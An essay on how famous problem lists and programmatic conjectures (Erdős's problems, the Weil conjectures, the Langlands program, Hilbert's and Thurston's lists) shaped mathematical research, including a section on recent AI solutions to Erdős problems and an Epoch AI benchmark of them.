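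In 2010 Gowers organised an open online collaboration on the problem. Its members did not solve it, but they reduced it to sequences in which the entry at position *ab* is the product of the entries at *a* and *b*. The entries may now be any complex numbers of size 1, and the sequence may be chosen at random. For these sequences, as in the base-3 example, only the ordinary running total matters. In 2014 Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa used a computer to show that no sequence longer than 1,160 entries can keep all its totals between −2 and 2.

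Tao took up the problem again in September 2015, after a reader of his blog suggested it was related to his current work. His proof splits the remaining sequences into two types. Some behave almost randomly, with neighbouring entries nearly unrelated, so their totals must spread out as a random walk does. The rest imitate a periodic pattern, as the base-3 sequence does, and a more direct calculation shows that their totals also grow without limit. To handle the first type, Tao built on a recent theorem by Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł and introduced a technique based on entropy, a measure of information. Number theorists have since used this technique on other questions about neighbouring numbers.

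### Distinct distances

In 1946 Erdős asked how few different distances *n* points in the plane can determine. A square grid repeats many of its distances, so it has only about *n*/√(log *n*) different ones. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement has fewer by more than a constant factor, and offered $500 for a solution.

Larry Guth and Nets Katz almost proved it in 2010, with a lower bound of about *n*/log *n*. For a million points, this is within a factor of four of the conjectured bound. They built on György Elekes and Micha Sharir's idea of counting pairs of pairs of points that are the same distance apart. If *a* and *b* are as far apart as *c* and *d*, a rigid motion of the plane takes *a* to *c* and *b* to *d*. In suitable coordinates, the motions that take *a* to *c* form a line in three-dimensional space, so equal distances correspond to lines that cross. Guth and Katz proved that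 there are at most about *n*³ log *n* crossings. If the roughly *n*² pairs of points shared only *D* distances, there would be at least about *n*⁴/*D* crossings, so *D* must be at least about *n*/log *n*.

To count the crossings, they used a polynomial whose zeros divide space into cells, each containing only a few of the points where lines meet. They built on Zeev Dvir's short 2008 proof of a version of the Kakeya conjecture for finite number systems, which had shown how powerful polynomials could be in such problems. Mathematicians now use this partitioning method well outside discrete geometry, including in the study of waves. The website still lists distinct distances as open, so the prize remains unclaimed.

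### Gowers on methods and theories

Erdős's problems look unconnected next to a theory such as class field theory, which grew around Hilbert's problems on number fields. Gowers defended them in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, published in the same 2000 volume as Atiyah's and Arnold's doubts about Hilbert's list. He distinguished mathematicians who solve problems to understand mathematics better from those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. The theory-builders, he wrote, often regard combinatorics as a peripheral subject of isolated puzzles. He replied that combinatorics does have a structure, which consists of general principles and methods that people carry from problem to problem, and seldom of big theorems.

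His main example was a short proof by Erdős from 1947. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair among 1,000 people are friends or strangers. A group of 20 contains 190 pairs, and the chance that they are all friends or all strangers is so small that the expected number of such groups, counting every possible group of 20, is far below one. Some outcome must therefore contain no such group, although nobody has to find it. The exact number mattered much less than the idea of proving that something exists by choosing at random, which spread throughout combinatorics and computer science.

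The regularity lemma, entropy and polynomial partitioning all support Gowers's view, though he is hardly neutral, having worked on two of the three problems himself. Solvers also borrowed as much as they contributed. Tao needed new results in number theory, and Guth and Katz needed Dvir's idea, so these problems partly served to demonstrate the power of methods developed elsewhere.

The criticism that Erdős's problems are isolated fits many of the others better. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a good number never drew much attention from mathematicians. Three famous successes are weak evidence about the typical problem in a collection of more than a thousand.

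### What the money did

The clearest evidence that a prize drew someone to a problem concerns Szemerédi. Graham said that Szemerédi took up the progressions problem because "he said he could certainly use the money", and $1,000 was probably worth several months' pay in Hungary then. Szemerédi gave another reason in an interview after he won the Abel Prize in 2012. As a young man he had shown Erdős a supposed proof about square numbers, and Erdős pointed out that it assumed the unproved four-term case. Szemerédi was embarrassed and set out to repair the proof. Both reasons may be true, since the embarrassment could have started him on the problem and the money kept him at it.

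Money is a poor explanation for the other two. Tao had been working on related questions and learned of the connection from a comment, and the ideas behind Guth and Katz's proof came from elsewhere in geometry. The largest payout followed a similar pattern. Erdős had offered $10,000, a sum he thought perhaps a little "rash" even then, for a theorem about unusually large gaps between prime numbers. The prize had been on offer for at least eighteen years when James Maynard and a team of four others independently proved the theorem within days of each other in August 2014. The timing suggests that new methods had put the problem within reach.

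The only count of payouts covers about 200 of Erdős's graph problems, which Graham and Fan Chung published in 1998. By 2017 they had paid out on three. This does not show that the prizes failed, because Erdős offered them for the hardest questions. The prize amounts probably showed readers which of a thousand questions the most experienced judge in the field thought worth years of work. A clear ranking would have had much the same effect.

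### Bloom's website

Until recently nobody had gathered all the problems in one place. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, started a list in early 2023 for his own use and put it online. He often had to decide what an ambiguous question meant. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that he hoped modern techniques would clear away the obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". In August 2025 he added a comment feature, which let amateurs work alongside Tao and other professionals.

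The latest count is in Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era*, which uses the database that Bloom and Tao maintain. On 17 October 2026 the database held 1,221 problems, of which 576 were resolved and 645 were not. In the twenty months before September 2025, Bloom changed the status of 111 problems from open to solved, or between five and six a month. Over the next thirteen and a half months there were 177 such changes, about 13 a month. The number of unresolved problems still rose from 640 to 645 because new problems were added to the database.

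This is the best numerical evidence that any problem list changed the pace of work, but it does not isolate the cause, because the comments, the media attention and better AI models all arrived within a few months of each other. Some changes record the discovery of an old proof rather than a new one, and Willems warns that the data do not show whether a model helped.

### Solutions old and new

In October 2025, OpenAI presented ten Erdős problems as solved by GPT-5, but the model had found existing solutions in published papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, called the claim a "dramatic misrepresentation", according to Smithsonian Magazine. The search was still useful, because his site had listed all ten as open.

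Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and his friend Liam Price made the same mistake with problem 333 that Christmas. They posted a proof, and within hours another user found that Erdős had settled the question himself in 1977. Price and Barreto had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it a problem was open, so they led it to believe the problem was easier. Ten days later they had a solution to problem 728, and nobody could find a precedent for it.

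Systematic searches produced the same mixture. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had gone through 700 conjectures marked open, solving four and finding forgotten solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved nine of 353 problems. Adamczewski and Bloom later counted nine statements from seven problems, of which only four were unambiguously resolved. Around the start of the year The Decoder put the success rate in a database of AI attempts at 1–2%, with most of the successes on easier problems.

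The table gives the outcome for some of the best-documented cases.

| Problem | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 333 | Sums of sets of whole numbers | GPT-5.2 produced a proof in December 2025, but Erdős had settled it in 1977 |
| 728 | When certain numbers divide others | GPT-5.2 Pro solved it in January 2026 |
| 1196 | Sets in which no number divides another | Price, Barreto, Tao and others published a solution in May 2026, with AI help |
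| 90 | Pairs of points exactly one unit apart | An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026 |
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture in 2026 |
| 74 | Infinite graphs that are nearly two-colourable | GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture in 2026 |
| 126 | Primes that divide sums of pairs | GPT-6 Astra proved the conjecture in 2026 |

The unit distance problem, number 90, was the first of these that mathematicians had long considered important. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points can grow only barely faster than *n*, and most experts believed him. OpenAI's model used algebraic number theory to build arrangements with at least *n* to the power 1 + *ε* such pairs, for a fixed *ε* above zero, and Will Sawin of Princeton soon showed that *ε* can be more than 0.014. Within weeks, Bloom,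 Sawin and two colleagues used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, on sums and products of real numbers. Mathematicians thus applied the method to a new problem, much as Gowers described, although here an AI model had found the method.

The result also suggests that Erdős's list may have misdirected people. A column for the Mathematical Association of America attributes the model's success partly to its pursuing the possibility that Erdős was wrong. If people who trusted his judgement spent most of their effort looking for proofs, they lost time because of how the conjecture was worded. Nobody has measured how they divided their effort, however, and some surely looked for counterexamples too.

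### Epoch AI's test

On 1 September 2026 Epoch AI published the results of Adamczewski and Bloom's test of five AI systems on 68 open problems. Bloom had looked for conjectures whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each system had one attempt at each problem, with a $300 budget, 72 hours and no internet access, and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean. Only a pre-release GPT-6 Astra solved any under these limits, problems 74 and 126. In further attempts with larger budgets it also solved problems 1, 548 and 571, for a total of five. The further attempts cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main run.

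A score of 3% is close to the earlier 1–2%, but these problems were far harder. Erdős called Problem 1, which dates from 1931, "perhaps my first serious problem". It asks how small the largest member of a set of *n* numbers can be if no two of its subsets have the same sum. For four numbers, {3, 5, 6, 7} does slightly better than the powers of 2, {1, 2, 4, 8}. Erdős conjectured that the largest member must be at least some fixed fraction of 2 to the power *n*. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be made as small as one likes. Its cheaper successful attempt cost $405, less than the $500 Erdős had offered.

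The systems may be more capable than the test shows, because a model can find an argument and still fail to write it in Lean. OpenAI's proof for the unit distance problem took 18 pages, while the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long. But Bloom chose the problems according to his own taste as well as Erdős's, and seven of them concern a single type of set, so the score does not measure ability across mathematics as a whole.

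The site has changed who works on the problems. It has brought in hobbyists such as Price and van Doorn, a customer-service worker who says the community has changed his life, and AI companies looking for a benchmark. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen of the problems over his career, has stopped trying. "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore," he told Quanta.

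## The Weil conjectures and the Langlands program

The conjectures that André Weil published in 1949, and those that Robert Langlands sent him in a letter in 1967, are programmatic, meaning that proving them required theories that did not yet exist. Mathematicians finished proving Weil's conjectures in 1974, but they have proved only parts of Langlands's. Erdős's problems are more separate, and solving one usually doesn't help with the others.

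### From nine points to 27

Weil's conjectures are about counting solutions to equations. One example is *y*² = *x*³ + *x* + 1, where *x* and *y* can only be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, the remainders after division by 5. These remainders form a field, a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The right-hand side is 1 for *x* = 0, 2 and 3, and 4 for *x* = 4. Each of these values has two square roots, so these four values of *x* give eight solutions. For *x* = 1 the right-hand side is 3, which has no square root in this field, so there are no solutions. Geometers also count one "point at infinity", which makes nine points.

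No remainder squares to 2 either, so one can add √2 and get a larger field of 25 numbers of the form *a* + *b*√2. The equation has more solutions there. At *x* = 1, for instance, *y* = 2√2 now works, because its square is 8, which leaves a remainder of 3. One could test all 25 values of *x*, but the nine points already settle the answer. For a curve of this kind there are two complex numbers *α* and *β*, whose product is 5, such that the number of points over the field of 5ⁿ elements is

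1 + 5ⁿ − *α*ⁿ − *β*ⁿ

With *n* = 1, the count of nine gives *α* + *β* = −3. Then *α*² + *β*² = (−3)² − 2 × 5 = −1, so there are 25 + 1 + 1 = 27 points over the field of 25 elements. Over the next field, with 125 elements, there are 108.

The numbers *α* and *β* both have absolute value √5, so the count over 5ⁿ elements differs from 5ⁿ + 1 by at most 2√(5ⁿ). According to the review of the lecture notes *Equations over finite fields* (1976), Emil Artin conjectured this bound for such equations in 1924 and Helmut Hasse proved it in 1936. Mathematicians call it a Riemann hypothesis because it is equivalent to a statement about where a function similar to Riemann's equals zero.

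Weil conjectured that something similar holds for shapes of any dimension defined by polynomial equations, provided they have no sharp points or self-crossings. The table lists his claims for a field of *q* elements.

| Claim | In the example | Proved in general |
|---|---|---|
| A finite list of numbers determines the count in every larger field | *α* and *β* give 9, 27, 108 and so on | 1960 |
| The numbers pair off symmetrically | *α* × *β* = 5 | 1960s |
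| Each number's size is a power of √*q* (the Riemann hypothesis) | Both have size √5 | 1974 |
| The length of the list depends on the holes in the shape that the same equations define over the complex numbers | There are two numbers because the complex curve is the surface of a doughnut, which has two independent loops | 1974, after partial results in the 1960s |

The last claim was the most surprising, because it connects counting in a finite number system with the topology of a continuous shape. Weil checked it on a family of examples where he could do both calculations. One example is the set of all lines in three-dimensional projective space. Over a field of *q* elements, there are *q*⁴ + *q*³ + 2*q*² + *q* + 1 such lines. Over the complex numbers, the lines form an eight-dimensional shape, and the numbers of independent holes in its even dimensions are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, the same as the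 coefficients.

### A modest paper

Hilbert announced his problems as a guide to the coming century, whereas Weil put his conjectures on the last two pages of a twelve-page paper, *Numbers of Solutions of Equations in Finite Fields*. Weil wrote that the paper would contain "nothing new, except perhaps in the mode of presentation of the final results". Milne (2015), in *The Riemann Hypothesis over Finite Fields*, recounts that a reviewer accepted this and described the paper as an exposition of known results.

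Weil gave generous credit to earlier work. Gauss had counted the solutions of some equations of this type, and Jacobi had sent him a better method in 1827. The subject was then largely forgotten until G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood needed such counts for a problem about sums of powers. Harold Davenport and Hasse had found the formula relating counts in a field to counts in its extensions. The conjectures had already been proved for curves, largely by Weil.

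Weil's proof for curves had shown him some of what the general case might require. He announced it in 1940 in a three-page note written in a French military prison, where he was being held for failing to report for duty. The note relied on a lemma he had not properly proved, and he later explained why he published it anyway: "in April 1940, who could be sure of a tomorrow?" To complete the argument, he had to rewrite the foundations of algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. Part of what he needed was in an Italian treatise of 1926, but its methods did not yet work over finite fields.

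### The missing theory

Topologists already had a tool, cohomology, that would explain most of Weil's claims if it worked over finite fields. Cohomology attaches vector spaces to a shape, one for each dimension, which record its holes. In 1924 Solomon Lefschetz showed how to count the points a map leaves in place by adding and subtracting numbers that describe how the map acts on these spaces.

Counting solutions is a problem of this kind. The map that raises every coordinate to the fifth power leaves the remainders 0 to 4 unchanged, but it turns √2 into 4√2, which is the same as −√2. A point therefore stays fixed exactly when its coordinates lie in the field of five elements. For the curve above, Lefschetz's formula would give 1 − (*α* + *β*) + 5 = 9, with one term each for dimensions zero, one and two.

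Milne points out that Weil's article neither mentions cohomology nor conjectures that a suitable theory exists, though Weil certainly knew that one would explain his claims. Others concluded that one should exist. In 1954 Jean-Pierre Serre asked whether a formula from his new cohomology gave the numbers of holes that Weil needed, but in 1955 Jun-ichi Igusa found an example in which it gave too many. Serre tried another construction in 1958, which also failed. He also explained to Alexander Grothendieck why the obvious approach, using vector spaces over the rational numbers, could not work. Some elliptic curves over finite fields have a four-dimensional system of maps to themselves, which cannot act properly on a two-dimensional rational space.

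The breakthrough came at a talk Serre gave in April 1958. In algebraic geometry, the usual neighbourhoods are what remains of a shape after removing the solutions of some equation, and they are too large to detect loops. Serre showed how to handle some of the missing cases with coverings, which are shapes that lie over the original in several layers, much as the turns of a spiral staircase lie above a circle. Grothendieck told him after the talk that "this will give the Weil cohomology in all dimensions". His idea was to replace neighbourhoods with coverings of this kind, even though the coverings need not be parts of the shape.

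But Grothendieck did not see how to begin, and he had other things to do. In 1961 the Harvard mathematician Michael Artin, Emil's son, asked if he could think about the idea. Grothendieck started working on it only after Artin had proved the first theorem, and the two ran a seminar on the theory in 1963–64. Their étale cohomology avoids Serre's obstacle by using vector spaces over number systems other than the rationals. It yielded every part of Weil's conjectures except those that depended on the Riemann hypothesis.

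By then Bernard Dwork had proved the first claim without any cohomology. In 1959 he showed, to general surprise, that a finite list of numbers always determines the counts. He used analysis with *p*-adic numbers, in which two numbers are close when a high power of the prime *p* divides their difference. Serre remarked that Dwork's calculation was like Weil's own, which Weil had tried to extend without success. The search for the cohomology theory that Weil's conjectures had suggested was still worthwhile, because the other claims were open and Dwork's methods also suggested that there should be a *p*-adic cohomology.

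The Riemann hypothesis part of the Weil conjectures was still unproved. In about 1964 Grothendieck and Enrico Bombieri independently found that it would follow from certain statements about how subshapes fit together, which became known as the standard conjectures. In 1969 Grothendieck called proving them one of the two most urgent tasks in algebraic geometry. His student Pierre Deligne proved the hypothesis without them in a paper published in 1974. He used étale cohomology, but for the crucial estimate he borrowed an idea from Robert Rankin's work of the 1930s on modular forms, a class of highly symmetric functions. The standard conjectures are still open except in a few cases.

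### Langlands's letter

Langlands was 30 and teaching at Princeton when he wrote to Weil. In *Functoriality in the theory of automorphic forms*, Langlands (2015) recalls that in 1965–66 he had been trying without success to extend class field theory, which had grown out of Hilbert's ninth and twelfth problems. He thought about giving up mathematics and decided to spend a year in Turkey. Once he no longer felt pressure to achieve anything, he started some calculations out of boredom, and during the Christmas holidays they led him to the main idea.

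Two equations show what he was after. Modulo a prime *p* other than 2, the equation *x*² + 1 = 0 has a solution exactly when *p* leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 4. Class field theory provides rules of this sort for a large family of equations, but not for *x*³ − *x* − 1 = 0, for which no rule based on remainders exists. A different kind of rule does. Multiply out the infinite product

*t* × (1 − *t*)(1 − *t*²)(1 − *t*³)… × (1 − *t*²³)(1 − *t*⁴⁶)(1 − *t*⁶⁹)…

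and it begins *t* − *t*² − *t*³ + *t*⁶ + *t*⁸. The number of solutions modulo *p* is always one more than the coefficient of *t* to the power *p*. For 2 and 3 the coefficient is −1, so there are no solutions. For 5 and 7 it is 0, and there is one. The product is a modular form, and it answers a question about whole numbers because of its symmetry.

Examples of this kind were known from Erich Hecke's work. Langlands proposed that they were cases of a general correspondence, in which the symmetries among the solutions of any polynomial equation correspond to an automorphic form, a generalisation of a modular form. He also proposed a broader principle that he later called functoriality. He attached to each group of symmetries a second group, now called its L-group, and asked whether a suitable map from the L-group of one group to the L-group of another always carries automorphic forms for the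 first group to automorphic forms for the other. The general correspondence is the case where the first group is trivial.

The letter followed a chance meeting on 6 January 1967, when Langlands and Weil both arrived early for a lecture and were alone outside a locked door. Struggling for something to say, Langlands began to describe his ideas, and he followed up with 17 handwritten pages. In his covering note, Langlands (1967) warned that he was certain of hardly any statement in the letter, and added that if Weil did not want to read it as speculation, "I am sure you have a waste basket handy."

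Weil was not much impressed. He received Langlands politely and told him about his own work, some of which proved useful, but Langlands is convinced that Weil did not try to understand the letter for a long time. In a letter to the mathematician Harish-Chandra, Langlands (1969) complained that Weil had dismissed "someone else's efforts without even trying to understand them", apparently meaning his own. Weil did ask for a typed copy, which circulated widely, according to *Letter to André Weil from January, 1967*, a page in the University of British Columbia's archive The Work of Robert Langlands. But Langlands says that many people, including some influential number theorists, overlooked its contents, partly, he thinks, because they did not know representation theory, the study of how groups act on vector spaces, on which his proposals depended.

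This slow start suggests that a great conjecture may not organise a field as soon as its author states it. Langlands spent his year in Turkey working out the case of two-by-two matrices in detail, and later wrote it up with Hervé Jacquet. Work like this gave other mathematicians something definite to build on, which the letter alone had not.

### Wiles and Fermat

The most famous correspondence in the Langlands program is older than Langlands's letter, and it first appeared on a problem list. In 1955 the participants in a symposium in Tokyo and Nikko circulated 36 problems. In some of them, Yutaka Taniyama suggested a rough version of the idea that cubic curves with rational coefficients correspond to modular forms. Goro Shimura made the idea more precise, and in 1967 Weil published evidence for it from work he had explained to Langlands that January.

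For a cubic curve, one subtracts the number of points modulo *p* from *p* + 1, which gives −3 for the curve with nine points modulo 5. The conjecture was that these numbers, one for each prime, are coefficients of a modular form. The curve *y*² + *y* = *x*³ − *x*², for example, has 5, 5, 5 and 10 points modulo 2, 3, 5 and 7, which gives −2, −1, 1 and −2. The same numbers are coefficients in the expansion of a product like the one above, with 11 in place of 23 and every factor squared except the initial *t*.

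In the mid-1980s Gerhard Frey argued that a counterexample *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ to Fermat's Last Theorem, which Hilbert had left off his list, would produce a very strange cubic curve, *y*² = *x*(*x* − *a*ⁿ)(*x* + *b*ⁿ). In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that this curve could not correspond to any modular form, so a proof of the conjecture that all curves of this type do correspond to modular forms would also prove Fermat's theorem.

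Andrew Wiles had wanted to prove Fermat's Last Theorem since he was a boy, but had worked on other questions about cubic curves. When he heard about Ribet's result, he dropped most of his other research and spent seven years on the modularity conjecture. His starting point came from the Langlands program. Every cubic curve has nine points that give zero when multiplied by 3 in the curve's own arithmetic. The symmetries among them form a group whose structure is simple enough for a theorem that Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell had proved around 1980 to apply. This gives a modular form that matches the curve modulo 3. Wiles then had to extend the match to 9, 27 and every higher power of 3, which is enough to identify the curve with a modular form. For curves where the match modulo 3 was unsuitable, he found a way to start with 5 instead.

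Andrew Wiles announced the proof in 1993, but it had a gap, which he repaired with Richard Taylor the following year. The result covered Frey's curves and many others. By 2001, Taylor and three colleagues had extended it to all cubic curves with rational coefficients.

Wiles's work on Fermat's Last Theorem is the clearest case of a famous problem redirecting research. The theorem had attracted people for three centuries, but professional number theorists had little reason to spend years on it while nobody knew a promising approach. Wiles had one once the theorem was linked to the modularity conjecture, which number theorists already thought important. He needed only a small part of what Langlands had proposed, though, and the modularity conjecture did not come from Langlands.

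### The lemma and the geometric conjecture

In the 1970s and 1980s Langlands and others tried to prove cases of functoriality by comparing formulas for two different groups. The comparison required certain complicated sums for one group to equal similar sums for the other. Langlands expected this step to be routine, so it became known as the fundamental lemma. It delayed the programme for more than twenty years, and many mathematicians published theorems that depended on it.

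Ngô Bảo Châu released a proof of the fundamental lemma in 2008 and received a Fields Medal for it in 2010. Jean-Loup Waldspurger had shown that it was enough to prove the lemma in a setting where functions on a curve over a finite field take the place of numbers. The sums in the lemma then count points on geometric shapes, so Ngô could compare them using étale cohomology and Deligne's later strengthening of the last Weil conjecture. He organised the shapes into families with a construction that Nigel Hitchin had introduced for equations from physics. Theory that mathematicians had built to prove the Weil conjectures therefore became an essential tool in the Langlands program.

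The geometric version of the Langlands program replaces number systems with surfaces, such as a doughnut with several holes. It started with Vladimir Drinfeld's work in the 1980s, and he and Alexander Beilinson developed it further in the 1990s. Roughly, it matches two large collections of objects on a surface. One describes all the ways of attaching a symmetry group to the surface's points, and the other describes how a partner group can act as one travels around the surface's loops. The first general statement of the match turned out to be wrong, and Dima Arinkin and Dennis Gaitsgory corrected it in 2012.

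In 2024 Gaitsgory, Sam Raskin and seven colleagues released a proof of the geometric Langlands conjecture in five papers totaling more than 800 pages. The reception was enthusiastic, and in 2025 Gaitsgory won the $3 million Breakthrough Prize in Mathematics, largely for this work. But the proof is hard for outsiders to check because it depends heavily on machinery that some of the team had developed for the purpose. It also leaves the original conjectures about numbers open. Langlands himself had doubts about the geometric approach, which uses abstract objects called sheaves instead of functions, and in 2018 he proposed a version that uses functions. Pavel Etingof, Edward Frenkel and David Kazhdan have since developed an analytic version too.

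### Do such conjectures set agendas more strongly than lists?

The argument that programmatic conjectures change what researchers work on rests mainly on two advantages. Mathematicians can work out much about the theory they need before anyone has built it, and they can then test candidate theories quickly. Weil's claims implied that the theory should give the right numbers of holes and obey Lefschetz's formula, so Serre and Igusa could test candidates and reject them within a year or so. Hilbert's sixth problem came with no comparable test.

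Partial results are also worth more in such programs. When Dwork proved the first of Weil's claims, other mathematicians could see which ones remained. The Langlands–Tunnell theorem covered only one kind of equation, but Wiles could use it because its place in the larger scheme was clear. In contrast, a partial solution to an Erdős problem may be only a weaker inequality, which a complete solution will make obsolete.

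The best evidence of influence in these cases is what people said and did at the time. Grothendieck's first reaction to Serre's talk was that it would give the Weil cohomology, so he must already have been looking for one. Serre measured his own earlier constructions against Weil's claims, even though he had other uses for those constructions. Algebraic geometers would probably have developed a better cohomology eventually, since topology had shown how useful it was. But without Weil's conjectures they might have settled for one less suited to finite fields, or taken much longer to start looking.

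One objection is that Weil and Langlands mostly assembled ideas that other people had already worked out. Weil himself stressed this. Langlands learned Atle Selberg's methods from a course at Yale and drew on Hecke, Harish-Chandra, Israel Gelfand, Ichirō Satake and Tsuneo Tamagawa, as well as on Emil Artin's theorem for the case where the symmetries are simplest. If the ideas were all available, someone else might soon have combined them. This is more convincing for Weil, who had a proof for curves and several worked examples to guide him. Weil was among the best-informed number theorists alive, yet he did not see the point of Langlands's letter. That suggests the synthesis was not obvious, though Weil's lack of interest in representation theory may be enough to explain his reaction.

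Another objection is that a strong programme can crowd out other approaches. When Langlands set out to learn algebraic geometry in 1964, he chose Weil's textbook, and he recalls that nobody in Princeton mentioned Grothendieck in the early 1960s. A few years later, Grothendieck's language dominated the subject. Such a quick shift can leave good ideas with few people to develop them. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to count points on certain curves, using little more than carefully chosen polynomials. Weil had already proved stronger results, so there was not much urgency to develop the method. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis nevertheless started from it.

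Stepanov's idea survived the programme, however. Bombieri soon extended it to all curves, *Equations over finite fields* presented it at book length, and *Weil Conjectures Exposition* (2018) still cites both Stepanov and Bombieri alongside Deligne. Any crowding out probably affected how many people worked on the method, and nobody has counted them.

The standard conjectures are a better example of the risk. Grothendieck thought they were the way to prove the Riemann hypothesis and urged others to work on them, but they are still unproved. Deligne succeeded without them, partly because he looked outside the programme to the theory of modular forms. A leader can be wrong about the next step even when the overall direction is right, and people inside a programme have more reason to follow that judgement than readers of a list, who can choose another problem.

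The comparison with lists is also biased, because the Weil conjectures and the Langlands program are famous because they worked. A fair test would compare all programmatic conjectures, including failures, with all listed problems. Hilbert's programme of the 1920s, for example, was as ambitious and well organised as either, and it failed in its original form. Mathematicians have surely forgotten other ambitious programmes that produced less.

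The distinction is also less sharp than it must be for the argument to hold. Taniyama's suggestion appeared on a problem list and later turned out to fit into Langlands's programme. Langlands agrees with Hermann Weyl that special problems "constitute the stock and core of mathematics", and adds that the difficulty is telling the examples that lead to important general ideas from those that are merely beautiful or hard. Hilbert and Erdős had to make the same judgement for every problem they posed, without a theory to help them.

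Weil's conjectures were precise enough for Deligne to finish proving them, but Langlands's dictionary still lacks a complete definition. Nearly sixty years after Langlands's letter, some of the work on his program still consists of determining exactly what it claims. Arthur (2025), in *Motives and Automorphic Representations*, continues to work on an explicit form of a universal group, first suggested by Langlands, that would classify automorphic forms and express the general version of the conjecture Wiles partly proved.

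## Prestige and recruitment as the way lists work

Geometers could work out from Weil's conjectures what kind of theory they needed. Most of the problems that Hilbert, Erdős and the Clay Institute posed came with no such guide, so something else must have persuaded people to spend years on them. A list may work mainly by assuring mathematicians that a problem is important, rather than by revealing it. Specialists usually know the open questions in their field, but they can't be sure anybody else will value an answer. When someone of Hilbert's standing lists a question, he removes much of that doubt. An ambitious mathematician can then expect honour for solving it, and a student can defend the choice to a sceptical supervisor.

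If lists work by certifying that problems are worth studying, the list-maker's reputation should matter more than the novelty of the questions, and listing an already famous problem should have little effect.

### The honours class

The usual evidence for the hypothesis is Weyl's remark that solving a Hilbert problem admitted a mathematician to the "honors class". He wrote this in an obituary of Hilbert more than forty years after the Paris lecture, and he did not say that anyone had chosen a problem in order to join. Elsewhere in the obituary he explains Hilbert's influence without mentioning the list. Gauss and Riemann, who had also worked in Göttingen, were at least Hilbert's equals, but no school formed around them. Weyl credits Hilbert's sociability, his long walks with students, and a record that made people trust his hints. He also credits the small university town, where professors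 had high prestige and young researchers with little teaching to do stimulated one another. Hilbert was certifying here too, but in person rather than through a list. This fits Gray's remark that the place and the person mattered as well as the problems.

The best place to look for solvers' motives ought to be their own lives, many of which Yandell recounts in *The Honors Class* (2002), drawing partly on what solvers and people close to them told him. In his review, Ruitenburg (2007) calls the personal stories the book's best feature but finds their historical significance debatable, and he complains that Yandell often gives opinions without evidence. A book about solvers is also unlikely to say much about people who tried a problem and got nowhere. Bieberbach is still the only solver to whom a historian, Gray, has clearly attributed a desire for fame.

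The publisher's description of Yandell's book repeats an old joke that Hilbert's list is "a natural introduction to thesis writing with examples". The joke implies that a listed problem suits a student. Hilbert's own students seldom chose one. Corry found only three theses out of sixty that dealt directly with the twelfth problem.

The honour also had limits. Gasarch, in *Joint Review of The Honor Class* (2013), recounts that Theodor Schneider, one of the two solvers of the seventh problem, joined the German army in the Second World War although he disagreed with the Nazis, because he hoped they would then treat him better. They still rejected his Habilitation, the second thesis that German academics need, without reading it. Gasarch also notes that the third problem gets the fewest Google hits of the 23, perhaps because Dehn solved it so quickly. A place on Hilbert's list was therefore not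 enough to make a problem famous, and much of the prestige came later, from failed attempts at the harder problems.

### Medals with and without a list

Fields Medals provide a rough check, because juries can ignore problem lists. Paul Cohen won one in 1966 for work that settled Hilbert's first problem, and Yu Deng won one in 2026 for work on the sixth. The Simons Foundation's *2026 Fields Medals Awarded to Four of World's Top Mathematicians* (2026) describes Deng's subject as one of Hilbert's famous 23 problems, and Deutschlandfunk's *Fields-Medaille an junge Mathematiker aus China, den USA und Kanada* (2026) says he worked on "Hilbert's sixth problem". Publicists and journalists used the list to explain Deng's work, but the jury's citation did not mention it.

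The other 2026 medals went to people who had worked on different questions. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which dates from 1917. Nets Katz, a specialist, called it the "holy grail" problem (quoted in Howlett, 2026, *Four young mathematicians awarded the 2026 Fields Medals*). Jacob Tsimerman had worked on the André–Oort conjecture, which dates from 1989. Neither conjecture is on Hilbert's list or the Clay Institute's. Smale and Freedman won their medals for work on the Poincaré conjecture before the institute published its list.

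Specialists already know which problems in their field deserve the highest honours, so a list can add little to their judgement. It may matter more to people who can't judge for themselves, such as deans, journalists and hiring committee members from other fields. They affect careers too, but nobody seems to have studied whether they favour people who solve listed problems.

### Landau, Thurston, Smale and DARPA

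Comparing Hilbert's list with less famous ones helps show how much the list-maker's standing matters. Edmund Landau, a leading number theorist who, like Hilbert, taught at Göttingen, presented four problems about prime numbers at the 1912 international congress in Cambridge. He asked whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, whether there is always a prime between consecutive squares, and whether infinitely many primes are one more than a square. He said they were out of reach given the state of the science at the time.

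All four of Landau's problems were still open a century later, although mathematicians had made celebrated partial progress. In 2013, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Landau mostly gave a collective name to old questions that were already well known (Goldbach's conjecture dates from 1742), so it is hard to credit him with recruiting anyone to this work.

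The American geometer William Thurston had much more effect. In *Three Dimensional Manifolds, Kleinian Groups and Hyperbolic Geometry*, Thurston (1982) set out his geometrization conjecture and other questions about three-dimensional shapes. The list is usually counted as 24 questions, though Quanta Magazine counts 23. Mathematicians had resolved 22 of the 24 by 2012, according to *Thurston's 24 questions*. The most famous answer was Perelman's proof of geometrization. In 2012 Ian Agol completed a programme of Dani Wise's by proving that every closed three-dimensional shape with a hyperbolic geometry has a covering with finitely many layers, and that this covering contains a surface along which it can be cut into simpler pieces. With that proof, according to *Geometric group theory and 3-manifolds hand in hand*, "essentially all problems on Thurston's list are now solved".

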